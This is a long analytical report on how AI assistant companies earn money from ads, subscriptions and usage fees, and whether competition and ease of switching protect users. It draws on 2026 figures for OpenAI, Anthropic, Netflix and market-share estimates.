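The generation cost itself is structural, so an assistant company can never treat an extra hour of use as nearly free.

This protects users less securely, because the protection lasts only while an answer costs more than it earns. It has probably already gone for short commercial questions, at least at the prices advertisers were paying in late 2026, and it is weakening for average answers. Ads brought in perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of what a short answer would have cost at OpenAI's 2025 developer prices, and wider ad coverage or a cheaper model could close the gap within a year or two. It would take longer if ad prices fell towards what the clicks seem to be worth.

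Research and agent tasks still cost too much for ads to give the company a reason to encourage more use. Even one ad in every answer, at the launch price of $60 per thousand impressions, would bring in 6 cents for a task that costs 20 or 30 cents. Somebody has to pay for such work directly, and as long as they do, the company has to satisfy that customer.

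## Testing payment by users

Customers who pay for an assistant can stop paying if it gets worse, an option Facebook's users never had. This can restrain a company only if paying customers supply much of its revenue, and it may not protect people who use the assistant for free.

### How many ChatGPT users pay

OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 8% of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

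The company's February figure of more than 50 million subscribers left out business plans, which the December figure includes, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The apparent doubling therefore overstates the growth. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports more than 9 million business users in February, and the table adds them to that month's figure.

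| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | over 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| Paying users, consumer and business | over 59 million | over 100 million |
| Paying share | about 6.6% | about 8.3% |
| Users who do not pay | about 840 million | about 1.1 billion |

The paying share is rising, but so is the number of people who don't pay, by about 260 million in under ten months.

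Paying doesn't always remove the ads, because OpenAI shows them on Go, a paid plan that costs less than Plus. OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are on Go, so the share of users who pay for a plan without ads could be well below 8%.

Still, a far larger share of users pay for ChatGPT than paid Meta to remove its ads, probably because ChatGPT's subscribers get a more capable product. In December, for example, OpenAI extended "dots" to the $20-a-month Plus plan. These are agents that run continuously, monitor a person's email and calendar, and use their own cloud computer to carry out tasks on the web. Mediasat reports that OpenAI has not said whether non-subscribers will get them.

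### Where OpenAI's revenue comes from

OpenAI does not publish an exact split of its revenue between consumers, businesses and advertisers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that sales to businesses had overtaken sales to consumers in the third quarter, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) reports that businesses now supply more than half of the company's revenue, up from around 30%.

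The 30% figure for businesses' share of revenue must date from well before the summer. Brockman said OpenAI's run rate grew 70% during the third quarter, which he attributed to business revenue doubling. If businesses had supplied 30% of revenue at the start of that quarter, doubling would have raised their share only to 35% (0.60 ÷ 1.70). Their share must have started above 42.5% to end above half.

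Ads supplied about 4% of OpenAI's revenue just before the holidays. Their run rate had reached $2 billion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the whole company's at about $50 billion. The less reliable Cyber Monday figure of $3 billion would make their share 6%. If businesses supply at least half of revenue and ads 4%, individual subscriptions supply at most 46%. That assumes OpenAI does not count advertisers among its business customers, which it has not made clear.

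OpenAI's finances would change little if it lost all its advertisers. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $500 million a quarter, less than 5% of that loss.

Subscriptions are also worth far more per person. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year comes to about $1.80 for each of the 1.1 billion people who do not pay, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. If 8.3 million more people subscribed to Plus, fewer than 1% of those who do not pay, OpenAI would gain as much revenue as it earns from all its ads. For now, it would lose more by driving away a likely subscriber than by showing one ad too few.

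But Meta's ad revenue shows how much OpenAI's could grow. Meta earned $196.2 billion from ads in 2025, or roughly $60 per user. At that rate, ChatGPT would earn about $66 billion a year from 1.1 billion people, more than OpenAI's entire run rate today. ChatGPT may never come close, since most of its conversations have nothing to do with buying anything. But even a quarter of Meta's rate would bring in about $16 billion, which would make advertisers about as important to OpenAI as subscribers.

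OpenAI's managers have begun to press for revenue from users who bring in little. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) describes a December memo in which Brockman told staff to aim directly at revenue rather than at proxies such as weekly users, who produce revenue only after a further step. Free users can take that step by subscribing or seeing more ads.

### How Anthropic does without advertisers

Anthropic takes no money from advertisers. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, about 80%, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). The rest came from subscriptions.

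The revenue figures in the table are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Largest source of revenue | Businesses, over half | Usage fees, about 80% |
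| Advertising's share | About 4% | None |

Anthropic's revenue comes largely from big customers. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, supply about a fifth of revenue. Either could put more pressure on Anthropic than any one advertiser could put on Meta. But they are paying for a model that works well, which most individual users also want, whereas an advertiser is paying for influence over the user.

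Anthropic still has users who pay nothing, and it warns investors in its prospectus that these users "may never convert to paid plans". It also calls individual consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". A sales funnel starts with the people who try a product and narrows to those who buy it. Anthropic has found that people who like Claude at home recommend it at work, where use can spread from one person to a team and then to the whole organisation. The New Republic notes that Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free plans to investors in much the same way.

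Anthropic treats free users similarly in its accounts, booking the cost of serving them under sales and marketing, according to analysts cited in Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*. That cost can't be very large. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, and at least $2.7 billion of that went to the cloud companies that resell Claude. That left at most about $470 million, less than 3% of revenue, for free users, brand advertising and sales staff together.

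This is a real alternative to advertising, because a free user who may bring in an employer is worth treating well. It works for Anthropic partly because its free audience is small. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If Claude carried ads and earned as much per user from them as ChatGPT, it would make about $300 million a year ($2 billion × 5.4 ÷ 36.6). That is less than half a percent of the roughly $68 billion a year Anthropic takes in at its third-quarter pace, so its decision not to carry ads is weak evidence of what a company with ChatGPT's audience would do.

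Anthropic also shows that a company can come close to covering its costs without ads. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, which is small compared with OpenAI's.

Anthropic's future revenue is less secure. Its growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to about 47% between the second and third, and many of its customers can cut their use at short notice. It has also committed to roughly $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, though it could cancel part of that. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that, unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic has no advertising business to cushion a downturn. Investors could see that as a reason to start one.

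### Billing by use

Billing by use gives Anthropic a reason to want customers to use more, and its growth depends on them doing so. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which means a group of customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. Subscriptions create a weaker version of this incentive, since a subscriber who reaches the limit Anthropic sets can move to a more expensive plan or pay for extra use.

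Charging for usage differs from selling attention because the customer gets the bill. Suppose a programmer's coding agent rewrites a file five times when two would have been enough. The employer pays for all five, sees the monthly total, and can compare it with the software it got. If the software wasn't worth the price, the employer can set a budget or try another model. A feed company bills advertisers, who welcome an extra hour of scrolling.

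Businesses move their spending between AI providers. Mint cites an analysis of about 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September.

Customers can see from a bill how many tokens they used, but not how many they needed. Much of what an agent writes is reasoning that the customer may never read, and few customers could say whether a task should have taken 20,000 tokens or 40,000. A company could therefore profit from some waste, as long as the total bill stayed too low to send customers to a rival. Unlike with advertising, the company's own customers pay for this waste, which limits it.

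### When the user is not the payer

When an employee uses Claude at work, the employer pays. Rijo, citing the prospectus, reports that employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each office worker who doesn't write code. An employer with 1,000 such workers would therefore pay less than $900,000 a year, which is enough for someone to check the total but hardly enough to check what each worker asked.

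The interests of employers and employees can also conflict. An employee may enjoy a flattering assistant that makes weak work look finished, and the employer would unknowingly pay for it. An employer may want records of what staff ask, which staff would rather not provide. Paying for the assistant doesn't protect the employer very well in the first case, and the employer's payment doesn't protect staff at all in the second.

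The gap is wider when another company builds Claude into its own app. That company pays Anthropic for usage and can recover the cost however it likes, including with ads. A companion app could run on a model whose maker refuses advertising and still make its money by keeping lonely people talking between ads. The maker would earn usage fees from each conversation. A model company's lack of advertisers is therefore evidence about its own app, but little evidence about products that others build on its model.

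### Netflix's ad-supported plan

Netflix is the best-known case of a subscription company that started showing ads after refusing them for years. In the first half of 2022 it lost about 1.2 million of its roughly 220 million subscribers, the first such drop in a decade, and its share price fell sharply. It introduced a cheaper plan with ads later that year.

A loss of half a percent led Netflix to end a policy it had treated as part of its identity. Losses that small hardly threaten a company's survival, but they change what investors expect, and investors had valued Netflix for its growth.

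Netflix introduced ads through a new, cheaper plan for people who found the existing price too high, and kept ads out of the plans people already had. In January 2025 it set its American prices at $7.99 a month with ads and $17.99 for the cheapest plan without them. At those prices, a new subscriber to the ad plan brings in additional revenue, but someone who switches from the ad-free plan pays $10 a month less, which Netflix has to make up from ads. Netflix therefore has a reason to keep ads noticeable enough, or the ad-free plan good enough, that people who can afford the higher price still pay it.

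In 2023 Netflix closed its cheapest ad-free plan to new American customers. They can still avoid ads, but they have to pay more, which is worse for people who could barely afford the cheaper plan.

Netflix's ads have remained a small business. The company told shareholders in January 2026 that ads had brought in more than $1.5 billion in 2025, about 3% of its $45 billion revenue, and that it expected the amount to roughly double in 2026. Netflix's ads reached that 3% share in three years, while ChatGPT's ads reached a slightly larger share of OpenAI's run rate in less than ten months.

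A paid service with an ad plan is still quite different from a feed. Netflix earns a fee from the viewer and money from the advertiser, and it loses both if the viewer cancels. The ads interrupt a programme that the viewer chose, so Netflix has less need to disguise them. Unlike a feed company, Netflix also has to pay for its programmes.

Subscriptions did not stop Netflix from wanting people to watch more, though. In 2017, five years before it sold any ads, its chief executive described sleep as a competitor. Heavy viewers seldom cancel, and another hour of viewing costs Netflix very little. The ad plan gave it a second reason to want more viewing. Each response from an assistant costs money to generate, so a company that charges a flat fee has a reason to limit use. This makes subscriptions a better safeguard against prolonged use for ChatGPT than they were for Netflix.

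The Netflix case partly supports the transitional argument. Slower growth can lead a paid service to accept ads, and a long record of refusing them is poor evidence that it will keep refusing. OpenAI turned to ads while it was still growing fast, with third-quarter revenue almost three times that of a year earlier. But Netflix subscribers who paid full price still had no ads after four years, which is long enough to be a reasonable test.

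Amazon treated its subscribers worse than Netflix did. In January 2024 it began showing ads to existing American subscribers of Prime Video and charged $2.99 a month to remove them. This was less risky for Amazon than it would have been for Netflix, because many people subscribe to Prime for the deliveries and would seldom cancel over ads in films. ChatGPT's subscribers are more like Netflix's because they pay for the product that would carry the ads. That would change if OpenAI sold ChatGPT as part of a larger bundle.

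### Who is protected

Payment by users looks likely to last because the reasons for it don't depend on the market being young. Agents and research tasks need more computing than ads can fund, and people and businesses pay for these tasks because they find them useful. Prices will probably fall as models get cheaper, and many subscribers may decide that a free plan is good enough, but the most demanding work should still need paying customers.

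An ad-free plan for those customers will probably last too. By showing ads to Plus subscribers, OpenAI would risk the $240 a year each one pays, and its ads now earn under $2 from the average non-paying user. Subscribers are presumably worth more to advertisers, but they would have to be worth a hundred times more to justify the risk. OpenAI is more likely to raise the price of the ad-free plan or remove features from it, as Netflix did.

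Subscribers may be less safe from influence over what their agents buy. Plus and Pro users in the United States can let a dot pay for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet if they confirm each payment. The advertising specialist Shirley Marschall told Digiday that once agents recommend products, sellers will pay to be recommended, and she doubts that even Anthropic would turn that money down. A commission from the seller would not look like an ad, and a subscriber paying $20 a month could still get an agent with an incentive to favor one shop. A monthly fee would not weaken the kind of persuasion that worked in the e-book experiment.

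Free users benefit much less than paying users do from a company selling subscriptions. They benefit a little because the company is under less pressure to earn money from them and hopes some of them will subscribe. But that hope also gives it a reason to keep the free plan worse than the paid one. Tighter limits and more ads on OpenAI's free plan make Plus look like better value. An extra ad brings in money from the advertiser and may also annoy some users into subscribing, though it could drive others away.

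The share of ChatGPT's users who pay rose by less than two percentage points over ten months in 2026. At that rate, more than four-fifths of users would still be paying nothing at the end of 2030. Something other than their money must keep the free version useful, most likely their freedom to use another assistant instead.

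## Testing competition and ease of switching

The freedom to switch assistants protects people who pay nothing only if switching is easy and a rival offers something better. Switching looks easy today, but it may become harder as assistants store more about their users and do more on their behalf.

### Why friends hold people in place

Much of a social network's value to its users comes from the other people on it. Suppose 21 friends use one network, each values having each of the others there at 1, and a rival network's better features are worth 5 to each of them. Anyone who moves alone gains 5 and loses 20. If all 21 moved together, each would be 5 better off, but nobody wants to go first. Facebook got past this by opening to one college at a time, so that many of a student's friends joined together.

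Most of an assistant's value to its user doesn't depend on other people using it. Someone who asks Claude to check a contract gets the same answer whether or not their friends use Claude. More users can still help an assistant indirectly by bringing in revenue for training and conversations to learn from, but so far this hasn't kept rivals from catching up. The July 2026 edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from a firm that tracks app use, describes the leading models as very similar and notes that competitors quickly match each other's improvements. In an earlier edition, *Gen AI Chatbots*, Blacker (2026) quotes a colleague who thinks the market could end up like video streaming, with several companies surviving on differences between their products rather than network effects.

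Switching between feeds has become easier, however, which narrows the contrast with assistants. Feeds now consist mostly of strangers' videos, so people can spend an evening on TikTok instead of Instagram without persuading anyone else to move. Easy switching doesn't guarantee a more useful product, as Facebook showed when it copied TikTok.

### How market shares have moved

The longest comparable record comes from the analytics firm Similarweb, which estimates visits to the assistants' websites. The figures for January 2025 come from the marketing firm The Digital Bloom (2026), and those for September 2026 from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026).

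| Share of web visits | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini | 5.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| Perplexity | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| All others | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Concentration index | about 7,560 | about 3,920 |

Economists calculate the concentration index in the last row by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. The September score is 56.4² + 25.0² + 9.6² + 0.9², plus the squares for DeepSeek (3.4%), Grok (2.3%) and Microsoft's Copilot (1.5%).

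The index fell by almost half in 20 months, which means the market went from being as concentrated as one with 1.3 equal-sized companies to one with about 2.6. The index is still more than twice 1,800, the level at which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. It has stopped falling, at least for now. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) gives spring figures that work out to an index of about 3,690. Since then, ChatGPT has regained almost three points of share and Gemini has lost nearly two, according to Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*.

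ChatGPT lost share because Gemini and Claude grew faster, partly by attracting people new to assistants and partly by becoming a second assistant for people who already used one. Infobae reports that ChatGPT's web visits rose from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September, so its loss of share doesn't show that users abandoned it.

### What each measure misses

Other measures give quite different pictures of the same market. A dash means that the measure gives no figure.

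| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits worldwide, September 2026 (Similarweb) | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | — |
| Web and app sessions worldwide, July to September 2026 (Graphite) | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | — |
| Prompts from a panel of volunteers, June 2026 (Comscore) | 50% | 30% | 11% | — |
| Daily app users in the United States, August 2026 (Apptopia) | largest | 17.2% | 14.4% | 17.7% |

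Web visits leave out apps, where most use of ChatGPT seems to take place. The marketing agency Graphite estimates that people opened ChatGPT 61.35 billion times in September on the web and in apps combined, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). If Graphite counts web visits as Similarweb does, less than a tenth of these were on the web. Graphite's usage shares, reported in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), give a concentration index of about 6,720, far above the 3,920 from web visits alone.

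Graphite probably undercounts Gemini. Gemini's 5% share would be about 3.8 billion sessions a month. Infobae puts Gemini's audience at more than 750 million monthly users in late 2025, so each user would have opened it only about five times a month on average. Gemini is built into Android phones and other Google products, and some of that use may not count as opening an app or a website. The six services Graphite covers also exclude Meta AI and Copilot.

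The number of daily app users is a better measure of how many people use an assistant than of how much they use it. Meta AI passed Gemini in August to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), but its users spend far less time on it than users of other apps do. Its churn rate, the share of users who stop using an app, was 53%.

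Comscore comes closest to measuring actual requests. It found that ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026). Its panel has at least half a million people, but they all volunteered to be tracked and may be unusually willing to try new products.

Surveys can measure AI use that doesn't involve a separate app. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, while 60% read AI Overviews, the answers Google puts above its search results. Google's AI therefore reaches many people who aren't counted in Gemini's share. But surveys depend on people remembering what they used and knowing what it was.

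ChatGPT leads on all of these measures, but the size of its lead is much less certain. The claim that it has fallen below half of the market depends on measuring share by number of users rather than total use. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT's share of unique users fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. Its share of total use is probably higher, because its users open it so often.

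### How many people use several assistants

Apptopia found that 86% of American chatbot users regularly used only one app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used three or more. It counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month. Earlier in the year, when it counted apps used even once, about 20% of users had at least two.

These figures leave out people who use one assistant in an app and another in a browser. *Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that about 20% of ChatGPT's web users also used Gemini each week, according to AI Productivity's *a16z's March 2026 AI App Rankings* (2026).

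Claude's users are much more likely than ChatGPT's to have a second assistant. The June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in May, 65.8% of Claude's app users also used ChatGPT, while only 3.7% of ChatGPT's used Claude. Together, these percentages imply that Claude had about 6% as many app users as ChatGPT (3.7 ÷ 65.8). But Apptopia's own daily figures put Claude's audience at about two-fifths of ChatGPT's, so it must have counted users differently for the two comparisons. The direction of the difference is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

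A second assistant doesn't necessarily replace the first. Apptopia compared people's use of an assistant in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival app. Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT or Claude then spent more time in Grok, as did Claude users in Claude after downloading ChatGPT. Only ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude cut back, by 13.5%. These users chose to download Claude, so some may already have been losing interest in ChatGPT.

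Most people therefore habitually use one assistant. They could leave it, but they have no second one ready. The switching-cost model fits them better than it fits the minority who already split their questions between two assistants.

### The rush to Claude in March 2026

The clearest case of people switching in large numbers followed a dispute over military use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports Sensor Tower data showing that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and that Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 March at about three times their usual rate. Many of those who left appeared to move to Claude.

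ChatGPT regained the lead in downloads on 6 March and kept it, though by a much smaller margin than before. In May it reached a billion monthly app users. Claude kept much of its gains. Its share of daily app users in the United States rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4% in August, according to Apptopia. The dispute can't explain all of that rise, because Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials in February promoting Claude as ad-free, just as ads were coming to ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits the commercials with an 11% increase in Claude's daily users.

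This episode shows that people can change assistants within days when they have a reason to, but they were reacting to a single, heavily publicised decision. Gradual changes, such as a few more ads each month, include no single event that would prompt people to leave. Two months later, most of Claude's app users also had ChatGPT, so many people had added an assistant without giving one up.

Copilot's decline drew less attention but was steeper. Its daily app users in the United States fell 84% between March and July, from 1.1 million to 181,000, before Microsoft merged the app with the version it sells to businesses. Copilot's audience was small to begin with, but the drop suggests that having a famous owner isn't enough to keep users who prefer something else.

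### What could make leaving harder

An assistant that remembers its user is more useful and harder to replace. ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations as well as a list of saved facts. Someone who switches to another assistant would have to explain their job, allergies and preferred writing style again.

Companies have made much of this memory portable. People can download their conversations from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool for importing memories from other assistants. The user pastes a supplied prompt into the old assistant, requesting everything it has stored about them, and then pastes the answer into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini the same month, along with a way to upload an archive of old chats.

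These tools can transfer simple facts, such as "the user is a nurse and dislikes long answers", in a couple of minutes. They are worse at transferring details that an assistant would find only by searching years of conversations. They also rely on the old assistant to list what it has stored about the user, and its maker could instruct it to give a short or incomplete list. The archive of chats is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on that list.

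Connected accounts, such as email and calendars, are less of an obstacle to switching than they may seem. The permission can't be exported, but the emails stay with the email provider, and the user can grant a new assistant access in a few minutes. Many assistants also use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, so outside companies can build one connection for several assistants. The risk of lock-in is greater when one company owns both the assistant and the connected service. Google, for example, runs both Gmail and Gemini, and could give Gemini better access to Gmail than it gives rival assistants.

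Shared chats could bring back the problem of the 21 friends. OpenAI added group conversations to ChatGPT in late 2025, and colleagues can work together in shared projects. Anyone can copy out the text, but that doesn't recreate the shared workspace, and the group still has to agree on where to go next. This matters mainly at work, but there an employer can move everyone at once. Friends who share a chat about a holiday no longer need it once the holiday is over.

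Agents with standing permissions are the most serious threat to easy switching. Someone replacing an agent that sorts their email, reorders prescriptions and pays certain bills can copy its instructions, but has to set up the permissions, payment details and logins again. No common format exists for moving a working agent from one company to another. The user also has to learn to trust the new agent, whose mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's. For example, it may pay a bill twice. People may tolerate a lot of advertising to avoid that risk.

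An agent could also make switching easier by opening the new accounts and copying the old settings. But the company the user is trying to leave could block automated exports on security grounds.

### Defaults on phones and browsers

Being the default can keep people using an assistant even when they have no data to export. They can choose another in moments, but they have to think of doing so. The search consultant Michael King told Digiday that Gemini was picking up "mainstream users who never went looking for a chatbot" because Google bundles it with its other products. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Gemini's share of daily app users worldwide had risen from 9% to 25% in six months, and suggested that Google's position on Android and in search might limit rivals' growth. Apple, whose phones are the main alternative to Android, agreed in January 2026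 to base a new version of its assistant Siri on Gemini's models.

Defaults have less influence when people care which assistant they use. Webster (2026), in *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, reports that Copilot is the assistant American workers use most at work, but the ranking changes completely when they can choose for themselves. Most people asking for a recipe probably care less about the choice than someone who uses an assistant all day.

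Courts and regulators have started to limit what companies can do with defaults. In September 2025, as part of the search case remedy, Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, but still allowed it to pay for placement. Meta banned other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, effective January 2026, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while the authority investigated. Such a ban doesn't stop users from leaving Meta AI, but it removes rival chatbots from the app where users would most easily have found them.

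### What portability law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to get a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. The right applies when the company's use of the data is based on their consent or a contract. Companies normally have a month to respond, so the import tools are much faster.

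The right to data portability doesn't cover everything an assistant remembers about a user. Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2017, it covers what people type and what a company observes them doing, but not what the company infers. If a user tells an assistant she is vegetarian, she can take that fact with her, but the right doesn't cover the assistant's conclusion, based on her questions, that she worries about money. She can ask to see that conclusion under a separate right of access, which doesn't require a format designed for transfer. California's privacy law also lets people obtain their data in a portable form, and the state's attorney general has said that inferences count as personal data.

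The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to provide continuous, real-time access to a user's data. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but its first list, in 2023, included none.

These laws are useful for conversations and saved facts. They are much less useful for agents, because a right to data doesn't guarantee that the next company's agent will work in the same way, and none of the laws requires a bank or shop to accept a new agent in place of the old one.

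### New entrants and open models

Users also need good alternatives to switch to. Training a leading model is expensive enough to keep most newcomers out. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A company also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and the computing needed to answer users' questions. Most of ChatGPT's main rivals either belong to a very large company or have raised billions from investors. If two or three of them gave up, new companies would struggle to replace them, even if users could switch easily.

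DeepSeek shows that entry is possible. The Chinese company's share of web visits rose from under 1% in January 2025 to 3.4% in September 2026, and Huang lists it with ChatGPT and Gemini as the three apps that together took nearly 90% of time spent in assistant apps in early 2026. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. Infobae points out that counts of visits to DeepSeek's own site miss this use.

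Open-weight models limit how far the leading companies can lower quality. If OpenAI gave free users a model much worse than one anybody could host, another company could offer the better one without paying to train it. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap varies with the test and may have changed, but even open-weight models that were a year behind would limit how far quality could fall.

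That company would still have to pay to generate every answer, so it would need subscriptions, investors or ads of its own. Open models therefore limit how bad a free assistant's model can get, but they do much less to limit its ads or any hidden steering towards sponsors. The limit also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models, and some may stop if they find it more profitable to keep them private.

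### Which parts of the competition will last

The most durable source of competition between AI assistants is that people can switch easily. An assistant is useful even if a user's friends don't use it, and the user can take a question to another assistant just by typing it there. That will still be true when the market has stopped growing. Switching is worthwhile because several companies offer similar models, but this is less certain to last because it depends on investors and large technology companies continuing to pay for training.

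The large free allowances are more likely to fade. Huang reports that OpenAI's US advertising spending in the first quarter of 2026 was up more than 800% from a year earlier, and that Anthropic's had risen even faster. Apptopia estimated in June that about 43% of American phone users had never used a chatbot app, so companies still had many first-time users to win. Once that group shrinks, large free allowances will attract fewer new users. Companies offer import tools partly because of the same competition. The tools help people switch to the company that offers them, but a company with more users to lose than to gain has little reason to make leaving equally easy.

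Switching assistants seems likely to stay easy for people who mostly ask ordinary questions. It seems likely to get harder for people who let an agent handle their email, purchases and routines, unless companies or lawmakers make it easy to move those arrangements to a competitor. Early evidence should come when an agent gets worse. If heavy users of agents stay through price rises or new ads that drive ordinary users away, switching will have become hard enough for companies to exploit.

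## Checking what assistant companies do as growth slows

The tests in the earlier sections predict how companies will behave under pressure. OpenAI faced such pressure in late 2026, when its sales stopped growing for two months as it prepared to go public. It had been selling ads in ChatGPT since February, so its conduct before and during the stall is some of the first direct evidence on the transitional argument.

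### How ads came to ChatGPT

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* recounts that in March 2024 Sam Altman objected to ads on aesthetic grounds and praised businesses whose users pay, because those users know they are not the product. That May he told a Harvard audience that he thought of ads as a "last resort". By June 2025 he was objecting more narrowly, saying that OpenAI had no current plans for ads and that letting payment affect ChatGPT's output would destroy trust. This objection didn't rule out a labelled ad beside an unaltered answer, so it left room for the ads OpenAI introduced eight months later.

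Competition briefly delayed the ads. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini catching up, Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of internal urgency. Jacobs reports in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that the company put off work on advertising, shopping agents and Pulse so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States with logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans.

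| Date in 2026 | Where the ads ran | Ad run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | — |
| Late March | United States, with three more countries announced | $100 million |
| 31 August | Just over 40 countries, tens of thousands of advertisers | $1 billion |
| October | 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers since launch | — |
| November | About 90 countries | $2 billion |
| 30 November | About 90 countries | $3 billion, scaled up from one day |

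Reuters reported the first two revenue milestones and the October expansion, which added 26 countries at once. The last row is the Cyber Monday figure, or about $8.2 million of ads that day, compared with $5.5 million a day at the earlier rate of $2 billion a year. 聯合新聞網 reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, did not want to oversell the number and said it would take time for that level to become normal.

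OpenAI's ad revenue is growing fast, but more slowly than the company planned. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that in April the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade. If revenue rose smoothly between the points in the table and averaged an annualized rate of $2.5 billion for the last eight weeks of the year, OpenAI would collect between $0.8 billion and $0.9 billion in 2026, about a third of its target for the year. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, had already told Reuters in August that the $1 billion figure was both incredibly impressive and terribly disappointing.

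Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, doubts the longer-term target too. He calculates that if OpenAI's ad sales grew as fast as Google's did in its first five years, they would still fall $67 billion short of $100 billion. When Google and Facebook started, companies spent about a twentieth of their marketing budgets online, and the two grew as that share rose. It is now above 70%, so OpenAI has to take advertising revenue from companies that already have far more data and experience. That could push OpenAI to show more ads, or to sell something its rivals can't offer, such as influence over the assistant's answers.

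### Two months without growth

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes unnamed people who said the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. They mostly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was still in the early stages of making money from AI and that its ad business was growing quickly.

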